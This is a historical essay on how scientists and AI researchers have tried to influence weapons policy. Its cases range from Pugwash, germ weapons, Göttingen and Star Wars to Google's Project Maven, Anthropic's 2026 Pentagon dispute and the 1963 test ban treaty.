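Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer both lost official positions, which suggests that their governments were worried about who had access to secrets and to decision-makers. Oppenheimer had given most of his advice on the hydrogen bomb in private. The twelve physicists who publicly condemned the bomb in 1950 suffered nothing comparable, and one of them, Seitz, later headed the National Academy of Sciences. According to Rabinowitch, Seitz wanted some influence in the 1960s over the political behaviour of Americans at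 Pugwash.

The Senate subcommittee's questioning of Pauling in 1960 is better evidence that a declaration worried people in power. The senators were asking about the petition itself, and exposing the people who helped with it would have made it harder to organise another. The passport refusals are much weaker evidence, since they began five years before the petition. Even in 1960, however, the government was divided, as President Eisenhower's diplomats were in Geneva trying to negotiate a test ban while the subcommittee investigated a petition calling for one.

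The penalties may have mattered most by deterring scientists from speaking out, though nobody can count those who stayed silent. After the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1950, the FBI closely watched scientists who wanted arms control. Its files on the Federation of American Scientists, which the young lobbyists of 1945 had founded, grew while the organisation declined. If fear kept scientists quiet, then government pressure partly explains why their later efforts were weak, and that weakness doesn't show that governments would have ignored a larger and bolder movement.

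### Giving up germ weapons

Biological weapons are a good test of the sceptical view because the scientists' demands matched the government's interests on some points but not others. The United States had been developing these weapons since the Second World War. In February 1967 scientists delivered a petition to the White House that Matthew Meselson and John Edsall of Harvard had organised. It had some 5,000 signatures, including those of 17 Nobel laureates, but President Johnson did not act on it.

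Meselson also worked in private. In 1963, as a consultant to the US arms control agency, he visited the army's biological weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where an officer told him that germ weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson concluded that this was a reason not to develop them, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and perfecting a cheap alternative would show poorer countries how to threaten American cities. In 1969 he put his arguments to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become Richard Nixon's national security adviser.

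On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks. The table compares his decisions that year with the petition.

| What the scientists asked for in 1967 | What Nixon did in 1969 |
|---|---|
| A White House study of policy on chemical and biological weapons | Ordered a review |
| A promise not to use either kind of weapon first | Promised this for lethal and incapacitating chemicals, and gave up biological weapons entirely |
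| An end to the use of chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam | Continued to allow tear gas and herbicides |

Nixon's response to the scientists' petition is what a sceptic would expect. He went further on biological weapons than the petitioners had asked, but rejected the one demand that would have restricted American forces in the field. The armed forces had little use for germs, which act slowly and depend on the weather, and nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had himself asked for the review that preceded the decision. The decision also let Nixon make a popular gesture of peace during an unpopular war.

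But low military value doesn't explain the timing, since five presidents had paid for the programme. An accident helped put the subject on the agenda. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. The petition and Meselson's friendship with Kissinger may also have helped, but their effects are hard to separate from the accident's.

A smaller decision, about toxins, is better evidence of Meselson's influence because this time his advice went against what the military wanted. The announcement had left open what would happen to toxins, the poisons that some living things produce, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them. Meselson wrote a paper against this in January 1970, and Nixon renounced toxins the next month. But Nixon gave up little by doing so, and keeping them would have made his earlier announcement look insincere.

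### Who decides what a government's interests are

Meselson told the government that it had misunderstood American interests. He did not ask Nixon to put morality above them. Many political scientists would similarly reply to the sceptics that even if a state always does what its leaders think is good for it, they have to get their ideas about that from somewhere.

A government's circumstances alone don't determine whether it gives up biological weapons. The Soviet Union also had plenty of nuclear weapons, so it needed biological ones as little as the United States did. Yet it signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built a much larger programme than the American one had been.

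Emanuel Adler's 1992 article on American arms control experts gives the fullest account of this kind. Around 1960 a group of physicists, economists and strategists developed the theory that nuclear rivals had a common interest in making a surprise attack unattractive. No two countries had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories rather than experience. Members of the group advised or joined the Kennedy administration, which adopted some of their ideas. The ideas later reached Moscow, partly through Pugwash, and the ABM Treaty put them into practice. Rival explanations for the treaty include cost and the wish for better relations.

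Historians of science have also studied the theory's origins. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes Benjamin Wilson's research on "stability", which became one of the most important concepts in nuclear strategy after 1960. Few leaders would have concluded on their own that they should protect an enemy's ability to destroy them.

Adler's account leaves room for the sceptics, because he accepts that politicians selected which ideas to use, and they had a choice of experts. Edward Teller, who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb, argued for more testing and better weapons with as much authority as Wiesner argued for limits. If a president picks the adviser who agrees with him, the advice changes nothing. In 1967 Johnson had an election to think about, and he approved his missile defence system against the advice of his own science advisers, even though they had a clear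 theory of the national interest.

No evidence could count against the sceptical argument if whatever a government does is taken as proof of what its interests were. Testing the argument requires records of what officials thought the government's interests were before the scientists spoke to them, and such records exist in a few cases. In April 1954 the Joint Chiefs wrote that a testing moratorium would do far-reaching military harm, yet the United States began one four years later. Either the government's view of its interests had changed or the people who held the old view had lost the argument.

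Adler and Rubinson are partly describing the same people. The experts whom the Kennedy administration listened to accepted that both sides would keep nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, and they argued about how many weapons to keep, inspections and the risk of surprise attack. Adler counts this as influence because they taught governments a new way to think about security. Rubinson argues that they gave up their moral case to keep their access to government. The experts probably did change how governments managed nuclear weapons, but they had stopped asking governments to give the weapons up.

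## Refusing the work instead of signing a statement

Scientists who object to a weapon can also refuse to work on it. Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and the project continued without him. People who favour refusal point out that a government can ignore a letter but can't build a weapon without skilled workers. The power this gives scientists depends on how many refuse and how hard they are to replace.

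### Belfield on AI workers' bargaining power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applies this reasoning to AI. Bargaining power here means being able to harm the other side if there is no agreement, while avoiding or withstanding harm to oneself. AI companies would lose a lot if their researchers left, and the researchers could easily find other well-paid jobs. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them to meet demand.

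Belfield looked at five factors that affect workers' bargaining power and found that four of them favoured AI workers.

| Factor | Belfield's assessment in 2020 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | They need constant maintenance, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity | Still true, though sales to businesses and governments matter more |
| Structure of bargaining | Few workers belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements keep many quiet | Little changed |
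| Dependence on skilled staff | Replacements are hard to find, and a skeleton crew could not keep the work going | Weaker, because AI systems now do much of the programming |
| Supply and demand | Companies want more specialists than they can find, though more students are training | Still true of the best researchers |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong: in a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, against 5% of all tech workers | Still visible, but companies whose staff object have kept supplying the military |

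Belfield cites estimates of the talent pool that run from about 22,000 to 300,000 people. Frontier AI companies compete for a much smaller group. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, loosely put the number of AI researchers in America at 2,000. So scarcity probably still gives the best researchers some power over their employers.

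Refusing the work gives employees much less power over the government than over their employer. Belfield treats employees, management and the government as players who can each veto military AI in the United States. When Belfield wrote, few prominent American AI organisations were developing weapons that choose and kill targets on their own, and changing that would take the consent of all three. But the employees of one company can veto only that company's participation. To block the work altogether, AI workers everywhere would have to refuse together, and Belfield was unsure that they would stay so united. As of 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI all supply the Pentagon.

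A refusal can therefore stop a state's programme only if the state cannot find other people to do the work. Refusal works more easily against a single institution. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because it had set up a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST could not hire replacements for the goodwill of foreign colleagues, and it soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. Its promise did not bind Hanwha or the South Korean government.

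### The Göttingen declaration

On 12 April 1957 eighteen leading West German nuclear researchers, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, declared publicly that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons. A week earlier Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had described tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons as little more than an advance in artillery. His government wanted them for the new West German army. The researchers replied that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb.

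Adenauer at first said the scientists lacked the knowledge to judge the matter, but within days he invited some of them to Bonn. According to the joint statement after the meeting, West Germany would not make nuclear weapons, so the government had no reason to ask the physicists to work on them. This promise was easy to make because West Germany had already renounced making such weapons on its own soil in 1954.

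The signatories had little trouble with their employers. Hahn was president of the Max Planck Society, the country's main research organisation, and Heisenberg directed its physics institute, so they largely ran the laboratories where they were refusing to do weapons work. Those laboratories stayed civilian, but the government had said they would in any case.

The declaration didn't keep nuclear weapons away from the army. Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally won 50.2% of the vote that September, five percentage points more than at the previous election, and in March 1958 parliament voted for nuclear armament within NATO. West German units received rockets and aircraft that could carry nuclear warheads, but American troops kept custody of the warheads. American laboratories had already done the work that the eighteen refused to do.

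The refusal would have been a more serious obstacle if West Germany had tried to build its own bomb. In late 1957 the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, secretly agreed with France and Italy to cooperate on nuclear weapons, but French scientists could have done much of the work. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement after he came to power the next year.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, paid for research on lasers, interceptors and other weapons, some to be based in space. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academics had signed. They included some 3,700 professors and senior researchers, and more than half the faculty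 of the country's twenty leading physics departments.

The signatories thought a reliable shield was not feasible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race, as American scientists had argued at Pugwash twenty years earlier. They also feared that SDI's managers wanted famous universities involved to help win votes in Congress. So they were withholding their reputations as well as their labour, and a government may find scientists' reputations harder to replace than their labour.

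The pledge had a limited effect on universities. In 1985 the presidents of MIT and Caltech objected that SDI officials were using their institutions' names to suggest support. But universities generally let individual researchers decide whether to take part, and the programme received far more proposals than it could pay for. Many signatories probably worked in fields that SDI would never have funded, so the programme probably lost fewer researchers than signed the pledge.

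Plenty of other people were also available to work on SDI, and most of its money went to defence contractors and the government's own weapons laboratories. Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for, but the programme's budget more than doubled between 1985 and 1987. The pledge may have added to doubts in Congress, although worries about cost and feasibility would have existed without it.

In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that finding out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work would take at least another decade of research. SDI never produced the shield Reagan had described, mainly because the technology was too difficult and the Soviet Union collapsed before anyone had solved the problems, rather than because of a shortage of physicists.

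### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees had more leverage over their company than the academics had over SDI. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. According to Belfield, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to work on weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a very large Pentagon cloud computing contract, although it said it also lacked some of the required certifications.

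Belfield's factors explain this success fairly well. Google needed the goodwill of consumers and of researchers who could easily leave, and the Maven contract was worth little by comparison. But employees had to start again with each new project. In August 2018 they learned that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China, and two of them called relying on staff protests "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

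Google dropped the pledge against weapons work in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post announcing the change, and argued in it that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and the Pentagon now uses its Maven Smart System. Google's departure may have caused some delay, and Belfield thought in 2020 that the protests may have lastingly complicated relations between the military and technology companies. That year the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, perhaps partly to win such companies back. But in January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

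### Anthropic's two restrictions

The management of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused this condition without employees having to persuade it first. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions on military use.

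Anthropic gave up most of these restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and it thought existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so it refused much less than the Göttingen physicists had. The restrictions were also only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

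On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

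On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed within days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

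Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own models. Government lawyers had already narrowed the ban by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

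The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, has sided with the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the court declined to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry about restricted models shutting down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

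Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported on 14 October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the second law stands.

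### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to buy from it. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* made this point about the March ruling, and the August ruling said so explicitly. The courts can decide whether the government may punish a company for refusing, but Anthropic's refusal could change military policy only if the Pentagon needed Claude.

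The Pentagon soon found alternatives. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified network, Tom's Hardware reported. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April generals were also calling small defence AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Maven work, which had also used Claude, had moved months earlier.

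In October Sankar said that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact. Stan reports that the new suppliers include Google, whose employees had forced it out of Maven eight years earlier.

Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Sankar told his interviewer that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. According to a Korean news report relaying the BBC, 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Pentagon had planned to finish the change by the end of August but took until about October because so many systems used Claude. So Anthropic's refusal caused months of extra work but did not get the Pentagon to accept the two restrictions.

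It may also have weakened the next refusal. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it, and that its first priority was now to have several. If a company objects to a military use in future, the Pentagon will probably already have a competitor's model installed.

### Could all the suppliers refuse?

In late February hundreds of employees at two rival companies, Google and OpenAI, tried to deal with this problem by signing an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. It asked their own managers to insist on the same two limits, and argued that the Pentagon was counting on each company's fear that another would give in. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also supported Anthropic in a brief to the California court.

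The letter didn't stop either company from supplying the Pentagon. OpenAI said its agreement protected similar limits, but the company accepted military use for all lawful purposes, a term Anthropic had rejected. The signatories could have put more pressure on their employers by threatening to leave. Some researchers have left over AI safety.

Even if Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon could have turned to xAI. The Pentagon also uses open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. Sankar gave Nvidia's Nemotron as an example. Once the military has a copy of such a model, the developer's staff cannot take it back by refusing to work.

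A government that has no substitute can also try to force compliance. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act before the Pentagon had replaced Claude, when it had the most to lose from Anthropic's refusal. A government can more easily compel a company to hand over a finished model than make unwilling researchers do good work on the next one, so researchers may have more leverage before a system exists than after.

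Anthropic has kept some leverage because the government still wants its technology. The Pentagon kept seeking a contract just after the blacklisting, and in August the government was discussing using a newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Administration officials do not entirely agree on how to treat the company. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A better model could strengthen Anthropic's position in future talks, but perhaps not for long. Michael thinks the lead in AI changes every month, or even every week.

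## What produced the nuclear test ban of 1963

Advocates of public warnings and advocates of private talks both claim the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a success, while sceptics see it as a bargain that three governments made for their own purposes. The American side is unusually well documented. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects sixty-five declassified US documents that show what officials worried about in private. There is much less evidence about Nikita Khrushchev, who had to change his mind before a treaty was possible.

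### The halt of 1958

President Eisenhower was interested in stopping nuclear tests long before he did so. In May 1954, two months after the Bravo test and more than a year before the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, he told his National Security Council that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he complained. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon thought that testing kept the United States ahead, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

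Eisenhower got different advice after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and he gave scientists a larger role in the White House. Hans Bethe, who had publicly condemned the hydrogen bomb in 1950, chaired a secret study of a test ban that reported in March 1958. It found that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify a ban, although small underground tests would be hard to detect. It also found that the United States should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would help to preserve an American lead.

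On 31 March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. It had just finished one series and the Americans were about to begin another, so Moscow gave up little by stopping, and the announcement greatly embarrassed Washington. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) quotes Eisenhower's complaint that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is". In late April his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned that the country might lose allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain, and asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

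Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed with Khrushchev to hold a conference of experts on how to detect tests. The scientists met in Geneva that summer as official delegates. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. Lewis Strauss, who had recently left the Atomic Energy Commission, objected to him in person. Eisenhower told him that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

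All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, so the Soviet halt lasted only about six months. Treaty negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October.

Public opinion clearly mattered to this decision, because Eisenhower and Dulles kept bringing it up in private discussions within the government. But it had worried Eisenhower for four years without stopping the tests. The new technical advice gave him an answer to the officials who said a ban would be dangerous and unenforceable.

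### Telling a test from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide. It releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, as well as a sound wave and a burst of radio waves. Each means of detection has weaknesses. According to the CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban*, for example, the radio signal is difficult to tell from lightning at distances of more than 1,000 kilometres. Together, though, they allow a country to watch for its rivals' tests without entering their territory.

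From a distance, an underground test may be detectable only by the shaking of the ground, and earthquakes shake the ground too. In 1958 the main way to tell them apart was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every seismograph should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so seismographs in some directions first record a push and others a pull. A clear first pull shows that the event was an earthquake. If the seismographs record only pushes, the event might have been a bomb, or an earthquake whose pulls were too faint to read.

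Most of the difficulty lies in telling small explosions from small earthquakes. Their first movements are easily lost in background vibration from wind, waves and traffic, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Edward Teller, who directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, added that a country could cheat by muffling an underground explosion so that less of its energy reached the surrounding rock. Carson Mark of Los Alamos, the other laboratory, disagreed.

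After a series of American underground tests in late 1958, the US Air Force's detection office concluded that many more Soviet earthquakes would resemble nuclear tests than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegates rightly challenged the figures. The office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

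On-site inspection could settle doubtful cases, since a team could look for signs of digging and drill for radioactive rock. Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the United States wanted to inspect only one in five unidentified seismic events. He calculated that this would mean 12 inspections a year if the Soviet Union had 60 such events, the maximum given by Soviet scientists, and 20 if it had 100, as the Americans thought possible.

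The table below gives the chance of catching at least one secret test in a year with 60 unidentified events, including the secret tests, if inspectors choose events at random and recognise every test they visit.

| Secret tests in the year | 12 inspections | 7 inspections | 3 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 69% | 47% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 43% |

Real inspectors would probably have done better by going to the most suspicious places, and in 1959 the American statistician John Tukey was working on how to choose those places. Whether three visits were enough therefore depended on how much risk a government would accept. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, thought that even an imperfect system would discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate, which had to approve any treaty, wanted a system with no gaps.

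Eisenhower liked inspection partly because it would put "qualified observers" inside a closed society, so Soviet officials had some grounds for saying that inspectors would gather intelligence. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

### How the moratorium broke down

At first the Soviet Union wanted a veto over inspections. In January 1959 John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted to continue testing underground, suggested banning only atmospheric tests until the two sides had solved the problem of verification. Dulles thought this was politically impossible because the United States would be blamed if the talks collapsed. But the deadlock continued, and in April Eisenhower formally offered a ban on atmospheric tests, which was later the main idea of the 1963 treaty.

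Khrushchev rejected the offer because he wanted a full ban. In May he suggested getting round the veto by agreeing in advance on a yearly number of inspections, although he thought "no large number would be necessary". By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend under a separate moratorium. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for their leaders to decide at a Paris summit in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement disappeared.

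Khrushchev and the new American president, John F. Kennedy, were both under pressure from their armed forces to resume testing. Khrushchev resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks but put off atmospheric ones until the following April. Wittner attributes the delay to Kennedy's fear of the political reaction. Even after the atmospheric tests had begun, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked two agencies to report on world reaction so that Kennedy could read their findings before he spoke to Macmillan (Battle, in *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*). Public opinion probably delayed the American atmospheric tests by several months, but it did not prevent them, and it had even less effect on Khrushchev.

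Linus Pauling, whose petition had called for an end to testing, also tried to persuade Khrushchev privately. In a letter from Moscow on 2 December 1961, he praised the latest Soviet proposals and suggested inviting American and British seismologists to work with Soviet ones (archives of Oregon State University, 1961). Four days earlier, the Soviet Union had withdrawn its acceptance of on-site inspection. There is no sign that Khrushchev took up the suggestion.

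### Black boxes and three inspections

A similar idea did better the next year, when three American and three Soviet scientists proposed "black boxes" at the tenth Pugwash conference, held in London from 2 to 7 September 1962. These were sealed, unmanned seismic stations to be placed in earthquake zones on each side's territory. The host country could not tamper with the instruments unnoticed, and outsiders would need to visit only occasionally to check them and collect the records. The stations would be close enough to the earthquakes to detect small movements that distant stations missed, which would leave fewer events to inspect.

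The proposal reached heads of government within weeks. Khrushchev mentioned two or three automatic stations in a letter to Kennedy on 28 September. In his reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the idea worth developing but said that his scientists wanted many more stations, along with a modest number of inspections. Macmillan told Parliament in November that the stations had limitations but deserved careful consideration (Hansard, 1962).

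Private notes from the London conference give an idea of how a suggestion could reach Soviet scientists. In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, Brennan (1963) describes explaining to Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, how a kind of combination lock could prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Artsimovich saw the point at once, raised an objection, and put the sketch in his pocket.

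On 19 December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered to accept three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year. He wrote that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. The offer was a real concession, since the Soviet Union had rejected all inspections a year earlier. Khrushchev also thought it was what the Americans wanted, because he believed that Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States might accept between two and four inspections.

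Dean denied it. By his account, Kuznetsov asked in late October whether two or three inspections would do. Dean answered "emphatically no", but added that the Soviet Union would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted the principle of inspection. They met again on 7 November, this time with a State Department official present. Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean says he then explained that "small" meant nearer to eight or ten, and Kuznetsov replied, "then there can be no agreement".

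The usual Soviet figure before the reversal of 1961 had been three inspections a year, so Kuznetsov could easily have understood a promise to be reasonable about a small number as a promise of three. The misunderstanding probably began that way, but it is harder to explain how it survived the November meeting if Dean was as clear as he claimed. Kuznetsov may have passed on only the more encouraging conversation, or Khrushchev may have decided to hold the Americans to it. Dean wrote his account in February 1963, after the Soviets had given their version at Geneva, and had good reason to insist that he had been clear.

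Kennedy corrected the number in his reply of 28 December, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). He also objected that the three proposed stations were outside the most active earthquake zones, so they would help detect events but do less to identify them. Khrushchev had called the black boxes a British proposal that the United States had accepted, but Kennedy had heard that they were a Soviet proposal. Kennedy pointed out that the American scientists who signed the Pugwash statement spoke only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. Pugwash's informality made it useful, but also made it easier for Khrushchev to overestimate American support.

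In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations. He still thought inspections unnecessary and wrote that he was accepting them only for the sake of an agreement. By April the West had lowered its demand to seven inspections, and Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev that the difference between seven and three "should not be impossible to resolve", according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

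### The partial treaty

Until the late spring of 1963, Khrushchev refused any treaty that did not restrict underground tests. In September 1962 he had been open to a partial treaty if both sides also suspended underground tests, according to a note in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. But the Americans had been trying since 1958 to avoid relying permanently on a promise they could not check.

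Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chairman of the protest group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev that winter and spring. Wittner credits him with overcoming Khrushchev's suspicions and persuading Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech, which Cousins helped to write. Kennedy gave it at American University in Washington in June, and Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July and agreed on a text late that month.

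Kennedy and Khrushchev both had China in mind. Kennedy's advisers had discussed military action against China's nuclear programme, and Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev might consider acting jointly. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, and argued that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had the bomb. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China as the one country that refused to cooperate. The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was getting worse, and Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy during the test ban talks.

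Soviet leaders were more afraid of West Germany. They disliked the American plan for a NATO nuclear force because they thought it would bring the Germans closer to having nuclear weapons, although Kennedy's officials saw it as a way to keep the Germans from getting their own. In August 1962 Rusk had suggested to the Soviet ambassador that both powers would be better off if none of these countries got the bomb, whichever country worried each power more.

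### What the records should show

If public opinion produced the treaty, officials should have mentioned it in private while they were deciding, and it should have affected what they did. American records show both. Eisenhower and Dulles talked about it constantly in 1958, and Kennedy held back atmospheric tests because of it. The treaty also banned the tests that caused most of the fallout, which is what people feared. Concern that China or West Germany would get the bomb doesn't explain why atmospheric tests were banned first, because a country can develop a bomb by testing underground.

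Several officials later said that world opinion had been decisive. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, credited "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that he agreed with Seaborg that the treaty "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Wittner quotes both men. Bundy's judgement is valuable because he saw the decisions being made and had no obvious reason to flatter protesters. But he was agreeing with Seaborg, so the two statements are not fully independent. World opinion also includes foreign governments, not just scientists and marchers.

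Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling most of the credit for pushing Kennedy towards the treaty. Wiesner had taken part in Pugwash himself, so he was crediting public campaigners outside his own circle. His account is probably the best single piece of testimony that a scientist's public campaign helped to move a government.

Public opinion doesn't explain the timing nearly as well. It had been strong since 1954, and the United States had offered partial bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The treaty came when Khrushchev accepted one. An essay in The New York Review of Books questions whether public opinion alone would have been enough and points to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis made both leaders more eager for an agreement, but Khrushchev was already writing about automatic stations before it began, and the talks stalled again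 for months after it ended.

If private talks between scientists produced the treaty, an idea from Pugwash should appear in official proposals and then in the treaty. The black boxes reached official proposals unusually fast. British Pugwash says the 1962 meeting influenced the signing of the treaty, but the treaty contains no black boxes, because it covers only tests that countries could detect without them. The proposal may have helped Khrushchev return to the subject of inspection after rejecting it in 1961. If Kennedy was right that the idea came from the Soviet side, Khrushchev may also have used Pugwash to try out a position he already liked.

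Scholars have given Pugwash more credit. Kraft and Sachse cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who thinks Pugwash generated ideas that shaped policy, particularly on the test ban. Admirers of Pugwash also say Robert Oppenheimer credited it with making the treaty possible. Even if he did, he had lost his security clearance nine years before the treaty and was much less likely than Bundy or Wiesner to know why Kennedy signed it.

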